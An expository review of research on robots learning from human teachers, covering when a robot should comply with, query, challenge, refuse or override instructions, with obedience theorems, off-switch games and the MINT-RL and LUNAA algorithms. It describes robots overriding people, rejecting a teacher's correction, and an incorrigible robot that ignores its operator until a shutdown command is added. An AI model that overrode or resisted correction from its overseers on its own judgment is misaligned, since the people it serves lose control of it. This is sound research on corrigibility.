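# Whether a learning robot should question its human teacher: how people react when an agent disputes their instructions

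## What does it mean for a robot to question the person teaching it?

In interactive reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and reward while a person gives it advice or feedback. This help usually speeds up the learning, but some of it is wrong. Because the robot also learns from its own results, its estimates can contradict what its teacher has just told it.

A robot arm is sorting objects into two boxes. The teacher sees an orange object in the gripper and tells the robot to drop it in the left box, since the last orange one went there. The robot's own results favour the right box, because the object is heavy and heavy objects go on the right, whatever their colour. Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, gave a task of this kind to 20 people in Darmstadt, few of whom had much experience with robots. The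 robot could sense weight through the torque on its joints. The people could see only whether an object was orange or blue, which was unrelated to its weight, and nobody told them the sorting rule.

### Where the robot's own estimate comes from

The *state* is the situation as the robot registers it. In the sorting task, the state combines what the gripper holds (nothing, something light or something heavy) with where the arm is, giving twelve states in all. The *actions* are going to the object, going to either box, picking up and dropping. After each action the robot receives a numerical *reward*: 10 for dropping the object in the correct box, −10 for dropping it anywhere else, and 0 for the steps in between. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state.

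Since most steps earn nothing, the robot cannot choose well by looking one step ahead. It therefore keeps a *Q-function*, an estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. Q-learning, one of the standard methods that Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, set out, corrects one entry of that estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

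The state is s, the action just taken is a, the reward is r, and the state that follows is s′. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the robot had estimated. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this difference is added to the estimate, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

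Suppose γ is 0.9 and the arm is at the left box with a heavy object. Dropping it there ends the attempt with a reward of −10. Moving to the right box earns no immediate reward, but the best action there is worth 10, so the move is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. After enough attempts, the entries settle near those values, so when the teacher says "drop it", the entry for dropping is about 19 points lower than the entry for moving.

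Early on there is no such difference, because every entry starts at zero and the robot has nothing to set against the advice. The robot also tries random actions some of the time to find out what reward they bring, so a proposal that looks considered may be random. A Q-function also contains no reasons, so a teacher can't tell from the numbers −10 and 9 that weight is what matters. A designer who wants the robot to explain itself has to build that ability separately.

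Whether the robot has an estimate independent of the teacher's depends on which part of the learner the teacher's input changes. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) sorts existing methods by that part, such as the reward, the policy or the robot's exploration. If the teacher's approval goes into the reward, the Q-function reflects the teacher's mistakes as well as the results of the robot's actions. Koert and colleagues stored the Q-function in one table and used a second to keep a running score of the actions the teacher had advised or approved in each state. A conflict is then visible when the teacher advises an action that is not the best one according to the robot's own table.

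### What a teacher can tell the robot

*Action advice* is an instruction about which action to take next. In the Darmstadt set-up, the robot highlighted its planned action on a touch screen and went ahead unless the teacher picked a different one within ten seconds. Stopping an action requires less knowledge than giving action advice, because the teacher only has to recognise a bad plan, not know a better one.

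*Evaluative feedback* comes after the action and judges it good or bad. According to *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the teacher doesn't need to know the solution here either, and only has to be able to assess the result. But a bad mark doesn't show the robot what it should have done. The feedback also arrives late, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that it may refer to one moment or a whole sequence. Corrective feedback, in Najar and Chetouani's taxonomy, names the right action after the robot has taken a wrong one, so the robot learns what it should have done.

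A teacher can also set *subgoals* before training starts, which give the robot extra reward for reaching certain states. In a cocktail-mixing task, Koert and colleagues tested a simulated teacher who added 10 points whenever a wanted ingredient reached the bowl. Subgoals are part of the reward that the Q-function learns from, and in that system they stay fixed throughout, so a mistaken one would distort the estimates the robot needs to detect the mistake. *Demonstration* means performing the task for the robot or guiding its arm through the motion. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, describes demonstrations as concrete and often intuitive to give, but they cover few situations and need a teacher who can do the task.

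When people can choose how to help a robot learn, they want to do more than this. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two robots learning and asked how they would help. The 204 answers included evaluation, correction and demonstration, but also giving information ("provide a map") and deliberately holding back. The last two don't fit the usual channels well. Information such as "ignore the colour" is neither an action nor a rating, and an algorithm that receives no input cannot easily tell whether the teacher is waiting or absent.

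### From complying to overriding

A robot whose estimates contradict the person's advice can respond more or less forcefully. The mildest response is to *comply*, which means it drops the heavy object on the left and takes the −10 penalty. Complying leaves the decision to the person, and the robot at least learns from the loss.

The robot can instead make a *query*, which is a question it asks because it lacks information, without claiming that the teacher is wrong. Baraka and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it meets an unfamiliar tool. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) lists two other kinds of query, in which the robot asks for a label or about a feature. In the sorting task, "does colour matter?" would be a feature query. The robot chooses when to ask and what to ask about, and the person decides the answer.

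In a *challenge*, the robot goes further and tells the teacher that their input may be wrong, usually suggesting an alternative, but leaves the decision to them. The Darmstadt robot did this with a message box. The message began with "I am not sure if it is a good idea", followed by the teacher's action and the robot's alternative, and ended with "Is that okay?" If the teacher insisted, the robot carried out the original action.

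In a *refusal*, the robot declines to do what the person asked and takes over the decision about its own conduct. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) had a person order a small humanoid standing at an edge to walk forward. It declined, first because there was no support ahead and then because the step was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it, it accepted the order and walked. So a refusal can be open to argument, but the robot won't act until the person gives a reason that its rules accept. A refusal can also include a suggestion. The handheld robot in *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) won't pick up another black tile when the pattern needs no more of them, and points to the red stack.

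To *override* is to act against the instruction without the person's agreement. The sorting robot would carry the object to the right box whatever the teacher wanted. One real example in Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, is a wheelchair that blends its user's steering with its own goal of safe navigation, and may change or replace a command in doing so. Guide dogs show where refusal ends. A dog that will not step into the road on command refuses; a dog that pulls its handler away from an obstacle has taken over. (Some authors use the word the other way round. For Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, an override is a person forcing through a command that the machine has refused.)

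A more forceful challenge is not always more annoying. Frequent questions can feel intrusive, as Mirsky notes, while a teacher may not notice an override. A robot that quietly discounts advice and acts on its own estimate overrides its teacher as much as one that grabs the wheel. The scale also fits action advice better than evaluative feedback. When a robot gets a bad mark, it has already acted and has nothing to refuse, so it can only learn from the mark, discount it, or raise the matter with the teacher.

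### Why the teacher's input goes wrong

In the sorting task, the teacher lacks evidence because the weights can't be judged by eye. Mirsky describes the same situation for remotely operated robots, which may detect an obstacle that the operator doesn't know about. The person who reaches for one more black tile has instead misunderstood the task, although the board showed everything needed to get it right. This difference probably affects how people react to a challenge, because someone who has lost count can check, but someone who can't feel the weight has to trust the robot.

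A more ordinary problem is inattention. Koert and colleagues noticed that some participants grew bored and distracted when the interaction slowed down and they could only judge or reject the robot's plans. Ten rounds of the cocktail task took a median of 1,668 seconds under those conditions, compared with 1,041 when people could suggest actions themselves. Baraka and colleagues note that similar actions may get conflicting feedback when a teacher's attention shifts or when several people teach the same robot.

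People also give feedback whose meaning the algorithm cannot interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people train a simulated robot to bake a cake, using only a sliding scale of reward and punishment. Although the instructions described these messages as feedback, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up next. On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most participants gave mostly positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. They may have meant to encourage the robot, or may have given up on punishment because the robot seemed to ignore being punished. The algorithm treated every message as a judgment of the current state. In the Darmstadt study, some people similarly rated how the arm moved instead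 of which action it had chosen. One participant kept marking the correct action as bad because the robot had first proposed a wrong one, and that robot learned poorly.

Not all of this is clearly error. The person who rewards the empty bowl knows what the robot should do next. Challenging that person would be a mistake, and it would be better to use a query or an algorithm that can interpret the message as guidance. Hilpert and colleagues treat variation in teaching as a clue to how the teacher understands the learning process. Baraka and colleagues consider it an open problem to distinguish poor teaching from a poor model of what the teacher wants. The sorting task avoids this problem because there is one right box and everyone learns after each attempt whether the robot found it, but many household tasks have no such check.

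### Trust, acceptance and liking

*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on the robot where it could fail them. Researchers often measure it by questionnaire. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) includes items on whether the robot's responses seemed reliable, whether it seemed to care about helping, and whether its way of moving made the person uncomfortable. A single score over all of these would mix reliance with warmth. The study also coded behaviour, such as whether people asked the robot for help or sought its confirmation. Researchers can also observe reliance by letting people see the robot's answer before they give their own. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) did this with a set of puzzles, followed by a trust questionnaire. Participants never found out whether the robot's answers were right, so their reported trust could not be based on confirmed success at the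 puzzles.

*Acceptance* is narrower and refers to whether a person goes along with a particular challenge. Researchers can count how often this happens, but the count doesn't distinguish giving in to a bad suggestion from agreeing to a good one. They have to ask about liking separately. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* added a standard scale of the social qualities people see in a robot, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) collected separate ratings of trust, appropriateness, empathy and blame for robots that complied or refused in written scenarios.

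Willingness to use the robot again is also a separate matter, and one way to measure it is to see whether people would give the robot another job. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), that willingness dropped after as few as two errors. The wording of the question matters. The Darmstadt participants said which input method they would prefer in future, so their answers are better evidence about the interface than about whether they would want a robot that objects.

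These measures can easily differ. A teacher who doesn't know the sorting rule may accept a challenge for lack of a better idea, while trusting the robot no more than a coin toss. Another may trust the robot in general but reject a challenge because they are sure about that one object. Some of the Darmstadt participants turned down a suggestion once or twice to see whether it would have been right, then began accepting them. Those tests would be rejections in a simple count, although they seem to be how trust began. Most of the 20 participants rated the robot's suggestions as mostly useful, but only eight accepted every one.

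## When would a robot do better not to follow an instruction?

Following an instruction can be a mistake for two reasons. The person may give an order that doesn't serve their own wish, for instance because their attention slipped. Or the order may be sensible given what the person knows, but the robot has evidence about the consequences that the person lacks. Most of the theory deals with slips, and much of it goes back to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which analyzes what a robot can gain by not following every order.

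### Noisy orders from a person who knows what they want

In their model, the person and the robot share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot carries out either that action or another one. The robot never sees the reward, so it has to infer what the person wants from the orders.

How good an action is depends on its *features*, such as how fast or how noisy it is:

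R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) lists the features of action a in situation s, and θ lists the weights the person gives them. The robot observes the features and estimates the weights. Each round is independent of the one before, so the robot only has to consider the immediate reward.

A *rational* person in this model always orders the best action. A *noisily rational* person usually does, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability that they order action a is proportional to

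exp( R(s, a) / τ )

where τ is the noise level. Near zero, the person almost always orders the best action. At very high values, the orders are random.

*Obedience* is the probability that the robot carries out the order. The *autonomy advantage*, Δ, is the extra reward that the robot can expect compared with a robot that always obeys. In round n it is

Δₙ = E[ R(sₙ, robot's action) − R(sₙ, order) ]

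where E stands for the average over everything that could have happened. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can only gain by sometimes disobeying. Disobeying here means overriding, because the model has no option of asking or objecting.

### Four orders

Suppose one of two actions, A and B, is worth 1 to the person and the other is worth 0. The robot starts with no idea which is which. At a noise level of 1, the person orders the better action with probability e / (e + 1), or about 0.73.

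The person orders A three times and then B. If A is better, they were right three times and wrong once, which has probability 0.73³ × 0.27. If B is better, the probability is 0.27³ × 0.73. The first probability is about 7.4 times the second, so the probability that A is better is 7.4 / 8.4, or 0.88. Following the latest order and choosing B therefore gives an expected reward of 0.12, while following the estimate and choosing A gives 0.88.

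The gain is much smaller when averaged over all the orders the person might have given. In the first round, the robot has only one order and follows it. In the second, two conflicting orders cancel out, so the robot loses nothing by obeying. Earlier orders can first outweigh the latest one in the third round. The robot then picks the better action 82% of the time, against 73% for the person's own orders, so its advantage is 0.09. This grows to 0.14 by the fifth round and can never exceed 0.27, the person's error rate.

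### What the theorems guarantee

The best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one (Theorem 1). It averages all the weights that are still possible, according to their probability, and picks the best action for that average. Because the reward is linear in the weights, this action also has the highest expected reward. Following the order is one of the available actions, so the robot's choice is at least as good in expectation, and its advantage Δₙ is at least zero. The advantage is zero in every round only if the robot always obeys.

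Under Theorem 2, if the robot's estimate converges on the true weights, its advantage approaches the maximum, E[ R(best action) − R(order) ], and its obedience approaches the probability that the order is the best action. A robot that knows the weights picks the best action, and because rewards are bounded, the rounds in which its estimate is wrong matter less as they become rarer. In the example, the advantage approaches 0.27 and obedience 0.73. Milli and colleagues also ran simulations with ten actions and ten features, in which the advantage rose and obedience fell as the robot learned. The robot could gain more by overriding a noisier person, but this took longer because noisier orders are worse evidence about the weights.

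According to Theorem 3, the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person is rational. If the person never makes a mistake, each order lets the robot rule out all the weights under which a different action would have been better. The latest order is then the best action under all the remaining weights, so the robot has no reason to disobey. Conversely, if the best possible robot always obeys, its advantage is zero. By Theorem 2 that advantage must also approach the maximum, so the maximum is zero and the person's orders were already optimal.

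A robot that must always obey therefore does worse in the example, by up to 0.27 per round. But the theorems assume that the person's wish stays the same and that the robot's model of the person is correct, and both assumptions are doubtful.

### When the person has changed their mind

Suppose the person wanted A for three rounds and then changed their mind, so that the fourth order, for B, was correct. The robot makes the same calculation as before, so it still gives A a probability of 0.88, overrides the order, and earns 0 instead of 1. If the person orders B again, the robot overrides that too. If they keep ordering B, the two options are tied after the sixth order, and the robot's estimate favours B only after the seventh. After thirty orders for A, it would take thirty for B to reach a tie, so a person who has been very consistent will find it especially hard to change course.

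Allowing for changes of mind would not settle whether the robot should obey in this case. After three orders for A, the probability that A is better is 0.95. Obeying the conflicting fourth order is better only if the chance that the person has just changed their mind is above about 24%. Otherwise, a slip is more likely. The robot would learn much more by asking the person.

Most research on inferring people's goals assumes that those goals stay fixed, according to Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) in *I've Changed My Mind*. Their cooking robot checks whether the person's actions still fit some recipe, and when they don't, it works out which earlier steps could belong to a new one. In a demonstration, one of the researchers began a berry smoothie and then added yogurt to a glass instead of the blender. The robot recognised the switch to a fruit parfait and fetched oatmeal. In simulations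 covering 870 pairs of recipes, the method found the new goal faster than the alternatives. However, it needs a complete list of possible goals, and it relies on the distinctive steps in recipes, which a bare instruction does not provide.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change from round to round, but fixes them all before the interaction begins, so the robot can't influence them. Some people also don't know what they want yet, as when they try out different ways to organise a desk, an example from *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). A robot that assumes each request reflects a settled preference will infer the wrong preference.

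### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

A delivery cart can travel at a slow, medium or fast speed, and speed is the only feature it represents. The best choice is fast or slow, depending on whether its estimate favours speed or counts against it, and no weight on speed makes medium the single best choice. The person orders medium because they want the soup quickly but without spills. The cart has no feature for spilling, so it can only treat the order as a mistake and will override it every time.

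Milli and colleagues use a similar but more abstract example to show why a robot with missing features is too disobedient. In their simulations, such a robot could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Robots with extra features obey more often because they can explain an order in more ways. As they learn, they give irrelevant features a weight closer to zero. In the simulations, these robots still did better than blindly obedient ones and eventually reached the maximum advantage. It is therefore safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

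Extra features make a robot more obedient, but they can also hide the fact that one is still missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that people push to correct its movements. A person might push the arm down to keep a cup close to the table when the robot has no feature for distance from the table. Their method estimates how well any of the robot's possible goals explains the push, and the robot learns less from pushes that none of them explains. But the more features a robot has, the more easily it can explain an input for the wrong reason, and a missing feature may then look like slight noise.

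A robot's starting beliefs can also be wrong. Suppose that in the two-action example the robot begins 90% sure that B is better. A first order for A lowers this only to 77%, so the robot overrides the order. It switches to A after three orders for A in a row if it assumes a noise level of 1, and after five if it assumes a noise level of 2.

In some cases the person can't correct the robot at all. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot finishing a four-block figure, with two blocks already stacked. One possible figure needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, then the robot places the last.

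Say the person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot gives that figure a probability b of only 0.25. A block at the side is the only correct move for the figure the person wants, and one of two correct moves for the other. It therefore raises the robot's estimate to

2b / (1 + b) = 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4

and the robot puts the last block on top. Placing a block on top would not have helped the person either, because that move fits only the other figure. Whenever b is below one third, the person has no way to get what they want. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help, since the formula already describes a perfectly rational person.

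Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the other figure could have made that clear by putting a block on top, so a block at the side must mean that both belong there. With a perfectly rational person, this works whatever the robot believed at the start. The result comes from calculations with modelled people, and real people may not consider what the robot will infer when they choose their moves.

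### Obeying first and checking the model

A simpler way to keep the robot's starting beliefs from outweighing the person's orders is to leave those beliefs out. A *maximum-likelihood* robot chooses the weights that make the orders it has received most probable. After a single order, those weights make the ordered action the best one, so the robot obeys any first order that some set of weights could justify. No other robot that acts on inferred weights is more obedient to the first order (Theorem 4). The proof needs a cap on the size of the weights, since otherwise larger weights could always fit slightly better. The assumed noise level doesn't affect which action the robot chooses, because changing it multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions the same (Theorem 5). In the block example, this robot would put the last block at the side, as the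 person wanted.

A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should follow nearly every first order, and Milli and colleagues turned this into a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a fixed number of rounds, ten in their simulation, and works out for each order whether it would have followed it had it seen no others. If the share it would have followed is clearly below one, the robot probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its estimate. A cart that received four orders for medium speed out of ten would score 0.6 and stay obedient. In the simulation, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them after the trial period when none were.

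The test can miss other errors. Carey (2017) showed this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* with a robot that registers a good action and a bad one as the same action, and performs the bad one whenever it selects that action. The robot predicts the person's orders perfectly during the trial period, so it passes the test and then does the wrong thing indefinitely.

Carey objects more generally that Theorem 1 holds only if the robot's beliefs are correct. In one of his examples, a programming error gives the robot a 10% chance of having a reward function with the wrong sign. In half of those cases it ignores the person and causes a loss of 50, which reduces the expected result by 2.5. Since the person can gain at most 2, no set of orders makes the robot worth using. Adding a shutdown command that the robot always obeys, whatever its estimates, raises the expected result to 0.9.

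Milli and colleagues had similarly recommended designs that err towards obedience until models of human preferences improve. A robot with a perfect model should decide for itself when to obey, but these models almost certainly contain errors. Erring towards obedience seems right for a robot that can only obey or override, because it can keep overriding unnecessarily for as long as its model is wrong, while obeying does no more harm than the person's own mistakes. The case for obedience is weaker if the robot can also object.

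### What it costs to let the person decide

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to approve or stop it. The robot has a reason to wait if it is uncertain what the person wants and the person is reasonably rational.

That reason is weaker when the person's answer is less reliable. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant that may book a hotel for someone. The booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. When asked, the person approves 90% of the time, and the approved bookings are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, because the assistant mishears or the person misreports their preference, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about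 1.2%.

The loss arises because the assistant must follow the person's answer. If it could hear the answer and still choose for itself, asking would do no harm under the usual assumptions about rational choice. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever the person said, so asking would be pointless. Neth worries that the robot's deference depends on its starting beliefs, which are as hard for designers to get right as the reward.

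### When the robot has evidence that the person lacks

A perfectly rational person can still give a bad order if they don't know enough, so Theorem 3 doesn't cover cases where the person lacks evidence. Learning robots will often encounter this. Milli and colleagues' robot learns only from orders, whereas a robot in interactive reinforcement learning also sees the rewards, and in the sorting task it can feel a weight that the teacher can't. The reasoning behind Theorem 1 still applies, so a robot that correctly uses all its evidence can expect to do at least as well as one that follows the order.

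Guide dogs are the standard example of helpers that should sometimes disobey. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog and its handler. The handler can tell which actions lead straight to the goal, but only the dog can tell harmful actions from harmless detours. The dog's best strategy is to obey unless the action is harmful, in which case it refuses and both stay where they are.

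However, if the dog earns a point for each harmful order it refuses, it scores highest in a place where the goal is out of reach and the handler keeps proposing dangerous steps. Hornig and Mirsky call this a *safety trap*, in which nobody gets hurt but the pair never reach the goal. The handler can prevent it by insisting on actions that lead to the goal, because the dog loses a point each time it refuses a harmless order. All of this assumes that the dog never misjudges a danger and that the surroundings don't change.

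Often the robot and the person each know something that the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

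| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for approval, the person should say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since that loses 1 at worst, and asks only about the newer code, which could crash the computer. Always deferring is therefore not the best policy, even when the person is perfectly rational and asking has no drawback.

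The assistant gains by acting alone here only because it can't tell the person what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can share everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. If the assistant could tell the person which code it has, the person would approve only the two matching combinations, and the average would rise to 2. This favors a challenge that includes the robot's evidence over a silent override. Partial messages are less dependable, and in some cases they make it optimal for the robot to defer less. A learning robot may be able to send little more than a partial message, since its Q-function doesn't contain reasons.

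## How can a learning robot tell that its teacher may be wrong?

A robot can protect itself from bad advice by ignoring a fixed share of all the advice it receives, even if it can't detect which advice is bad. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) simulated this in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, using a robot that wipes a table and an artificial trainer that had already learned the task. The trainer gave advice about a quarter of the time. They varied how much of the trainer's advice was correct and how often the robot followed it (*learner obedience*).

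Perfect advice helped greatly, even when the robot followed only a quarter of it. When 75% of the advice was correct, the robot did no better than one that learned alone, and more frequent advice slightly lowered its reward. Mistakes are serious in this task because some of them, such as trying to pick up the cup while holding the sponge, end the attempt. With 80% correct advice, the robot performed much as it would have alone, and with 95% it performed almost as if all the advice had been right.

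A mostly disobedient robot did much better than an obedient one when the trainer was poor, but obedience helped when the trainer was good. The disobedient robot ignored advice at random, so it rejected good advice along with bad. The best level of obedience also depended on the trainer's error rate, which a real robot wouldn't know. To do better, the robot needs some sign that a particular piece of advice is doubtful.

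### Self-confidence on a timer

The Darmstadt sorting robot checked its own Q-function for that sign. Its algorithm, which Koert and colleagues call MINT-RL, also uses the separate table of advice scores. An action's score in a given state rises by one when the teacher advises the action or marks it as good, and falls by one when the teacher stops it or marks it as bad.

The robot's *self-confidence*, β, is a number from 0 to 1 that affects which action the robot proposes and whether it challenges the teacher's advice. Before each step, the robot proposes the action with the highest advice score with probability 1 − β, and otherwise uses its Q-function to choose. It also uses its Q-function if all the advice scores are equal. If the teacher then advises an action that isn't the best one according to the Q-function, the robot challenges that advice with probability β. If it doesn't challenge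 the advice, it follows it.

Say β is 0.4 and the arm is holding a heavy object at the left box, where the teacher has told it three times to drop heavy objects. The Q-function favours the right box. Because of the earlier advice, the robot proposes dropping the object with probability 0.6. If the teacher lets this proposal stand, the robot repeats the old mistake without any challenge, since it only challenges advice that the teacher actively gives. If the teacher orders the drop, the robot challenges the order with probability 0.4. (The printed pseudocode can be read differently, with the robot silently dropping any doubtful advice that it doesn't challenge. The text of the paper is clear that a robot with low self-confidence follows its teacher.)

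Ideally, β would measure how good the robot's policy is in the current state. In the experiment, it depended only on the number of attempts. It stayed at 0 for the first seven, then rose by 0.2 per attempt until it reached 1, at which point the robot challenged every piece of advice that its Q-function ranked below another action. Koert and colleagues chose these values by hand, based on how long the robot usually took to learn the sorting task. They acknowledge that this β doesn't represent real confidence in the policy. A robot that had learned very little by the twelfth attempt would still have challenged all such advice.

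This weakness doesn't show in the sorting task because the same action always has the same result. Dropping one heavy object in the left box is enough to make that entry in the Q-function negative, and the robot is then right to object. If an action sometimes worked and sometimes failed, a single lucky result could make the Q-function conflict with good advice, and β would still rise.

Koert and colleagues first tested the idea with a simulated teacher that correctly advised the robot to go to the object and pick it up, but chose a box at random. When the robot always followed this advice, the random choices slowed its learning. With a rising β, it learned slightly faster than a robot with no teacher, whether the input was action advice or evaluative feedback. But the simulated teacher accepted every challenge. A teacher who insisted would keep sending objects to the wrong box, although the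 robot would still learn from the penalties.

All the robots taught by the 20 real participants learned the task within 20 attempts. The median was 12 attempts when people could suggest actions and 11 when they could only stop and rate them, compared with 16.5 for a simulated robot that learned alone. This is good evidence that people helped despite not knowing the sorting rule. It is weaker evidence that the robot's self-confidence helped, because no participant taught a robot without it, and the gain may have come mostly from people's advice on the basic steps.

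### Scoring each piece of advice

A timer applies equally to all of a teacher's advice, but a teacher who can't tell which box is right still knows that the robot should pick up the object first. In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) therefore estimate *advice reliability* separately for each state and action. Their algorithm, LUNAA, combines three indicators, each between 0 and 1.

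*Consistency* is based on the last ten pieces of advice that the teacher gave in the same state:

consistency = max( 0, (share that agrees with the current advice − 0.5) / 0.5 )

The value is 1 if all ten agree and 0 if half or fewer do. The first piece of advice in any state always scores 1 because there is no earlier advice to compare it with.

The *hindsight* indicator, which the paper calls retrospective optimality, compares results. For each piece of advice, the robot stores B, the highest total reward from any attempt in which the teacher gave that advice in that state. It then places B on a scale between the lowest and highest values stored for any advice:

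hindsight = (B − lowest B) / (highest B − lowest B)

In the sorting task, suppose that every attempt in which the teacher said to drop a heavy object on the left ended with a reward of −10, while other advice led to a reward of 10. The hindsight value of the advice to drop it on the left is then (−10 + 10) / (10 + 10) = 0.

*Hesitation* is the only indicator that lets the robot doubt advice before it has any experience of its own. The robot measures how long the teacher takes to choose an action and how much their face moves during that time. It converts each measurement into a certainty score, which is close to 1 for a quick choice or a still face, and then combines the two scores.

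LUNAA takes the lowest of the three values as the advice reliability, so a single bad sign is enough to cast doubt on the advice. The robot then rejects the advice with probability

max( 1 − advice reliability, β )

Suppose the teacher tells the robot to go to the left box, and seven of the last ten pieces of advice in that state were the same. Consistency is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. If hindsight is 0.9 and the certainty score is 0.8, the advice reliability is 0.4. With a self-confidence of 0.2, the robot rejects the advice with probability 0.6. If all ten had been the same, reliability would have been 0.8 and the robot would have rejected the advice with probability 0.2.

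When the teacher gives no advice, the same kind of calculation decides whether the robot relies on its Q-function or on its record of earlier advice. The less reliable that advice, the more often it uses the Q-function. (One equation in the paper has the two options the wrong way round, but the algorithm itself is clear.)

A LUNAA robot that rejects advice simply follows its own policy, so it overrides the teacher, whereas a MINT-RL robot only challenges them.

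That makes it more serious that the consistency rule can lead the robot to reject a teacher's correction. If a teacher advises the left box ten times, realises that this was wrong, and switches to the right box, only one of the last ten pieces of advice agrees with the new instruction. Its consistency is therefore 0, and the robot is certain to reject it. The correction scores above 0 only the sixth time the teacher gives it, and even then it scores just 0.2. This does no harm if the robot's own policy has already found the right box, but otherwise the robot ignores the teacher's advice just when it has become correct.

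The hindsight rule also has a flaw, because the published algorithm records the teacher's advice whether or not the robot followed it. If the robot succeeds by rejecting a bad instruction, the algorithm credits the instruction with the success and treats it as more reliable the next time.

### The confident teacher who is always wrong in the same way

Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA in a *gridworld*, a simulated board of 4 × 5 squares on which the robot moves one square at a time. The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for entering a fire, and lost 1 for every other step. A simulated teacher gave advice for the first 20 attempts. The advice was wrong on only one square, where the correct move was to the right.

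In one version of the test, the teacher picked one of the three wrong directions at random on that square. No single direction was likely to make up much more than half of the advice for long, so consistency was usually low. Using only consistency and hindsight, LUNAA learned significantly faster than a robot whose self-confidence rose on a schedule, and faster than a robot without a teacher.

In the other version, the teacher always said "up". LUNAA did no better than the schedule, and both learned significantly more slowly than a robot with no teacher. Consistency didn't help because the advice never varied. Hindsight probably failed because the mistake lost the robot few points. If the best attempt earned 94 points, the worst −100, and the best attempt that followed the bad advice 92, the hindsight value would be 192 / 194, or about 0.99. In the sorting task, the wrong box ends the attempt,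 so the hindsight value can drop to 0.

Adding hesitation solved the problem in the simulation, and LUNAA learned faster than all the alternatives. But the researchers had designed the simulated teacher so that its certainty nearly always showed whether its advice was correct. It gave certainty signals between 0.8 and 1 with correct advice and between 0 and 0.2 with wrong advice, with an error rate of 5%. When wrong advice came with signs of certainty half the time, the robot learned more slowly than it would have alone.

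A teacher who is confident, consistent and wrong is therefore still hard to detect. If all ten pieces of advice agree, hindsight is 0.99 and the certainty score is 0.9, the advice reliability is 0.9. With a self-confidence of 0.2, the robot then rejects the advice only one time in five. The robot will eventually take over as β rises, but it would do so just as soon if the teacher were right.

Real people behaved like this in one of Scherf and colleagues' sorting experiments, which had 28 participants, most with little experience of robots. The task was again to sort orange and blue objects by weight, but the boxes now had labels in matching colours. In the first part, participants did not find out whether an object had gone into the correct box. They were wrong more often about boxes than about basic steps such as grasping. Yet they gave advice about boxes slightly faster, with a median of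 1.60 seconds against 1.81, so a robot that relied on response time would have trusted the worse advice more.

Even so, LUNAA worked well with these participants' advice. The researchers recorded it, replayed it to simulated learners for their first eight attempts, and then let the learners continue alone. With consistency and hindsight, the learners were significantly faster than with the schedule or without any advice. This is probably because the robot's states included weight but not colour. A participant who sent every orange object to the orange box was following one rule, but the robot's records showed advice to go sometimes to one box and sometimes to the other in the same state, "holding something heavy". The rule would have looked consistent if all the heavy objects had been orange.

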